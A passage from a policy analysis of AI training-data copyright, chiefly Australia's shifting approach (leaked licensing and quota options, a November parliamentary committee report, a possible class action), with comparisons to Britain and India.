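Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, argued in February 2026 that the Indian government should first study the market for training data, because a compulsory scheme might displace private deals that were already working. The British government has a similar reason for waiting. A British statutory licence would probably face the same combination of opponents, since most UK right holders want to keep the power to refuse and OpenAI has already objected to compulsory licensing.

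### Australia's change of course

Australia is closer to legislating than Britain, though its government had seemed firmly in favour of licensing. It ruled out a data mining exception in October 2025. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). Two months later, a leak revealed that ministers were considering ways to allow training on local content (Information Age, *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed*, 2026).

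The options reportedly included statutory licensing, extended collective licensing and a quota. In October, the News Media Alliance (2026) published a protest letter describing one version, in which a developer would gain protection from copyright claims by paying into a fund or signing a set number of deals. The signatories called this a data mining exception "in all but name".

Concerns about the quota are reasonable. If the government required 20 deals, a developer could sign deals with 20 large publishers and record labels, and would then be free to use the work of thousands of smaller right holders, who would have no payment and no claim. The government could reserve some deals for small right holders or collecting societies, but it would also have to set a minimum price, or developers could meet the quota with token payments.

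An Australian parliamentary committee published a report on 24 November with more than 40 recommendations on AI, including a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. One recommendation asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that break the rules. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, notes that the committee did not explain how payment would work, and that it wanted both stronger copyright and continued AI investment. If the scheme covered only training in Australia, as the recommendation's wording suggests, developers could avoid it by training elsewhere.

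Lawsuits could complicate any payment scheme. Four days before the committee reported, the law firm Shine Lawyers began looking into a class action against developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Bansal explains that a payment scheme would let training go ahead for a price, while the claimants would argue that developers should have asked permission first. Any government that introduced compulsory payment, including Britain's, would have to decide whether the scheme also settled claims over past training.

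Australian right holders had hoped that developers would negotiate licences once the government ruled out a copyright exception. The music collecting society APRA AMCOS told the committee that no major AI platform had asked for a licence in Australia in four years. The society wants stronger action, and most of those four years came before the government ruled out an exception, but its account is consistent with the slow progress of collective licences in Britain. Developers that can train in another country do not have to seek licences even if Australia or Britain refuses an exception.

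Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended waiting three years before creating any specific copyright exemption for AI, according to the Digital Creators Coalition. Like the British policy, this would mean waiting, but it would also give both industries a date to plan for. The Australian government has not adopted the recommendation and is still consulting. Bansal expects draft legislation in early 2027.
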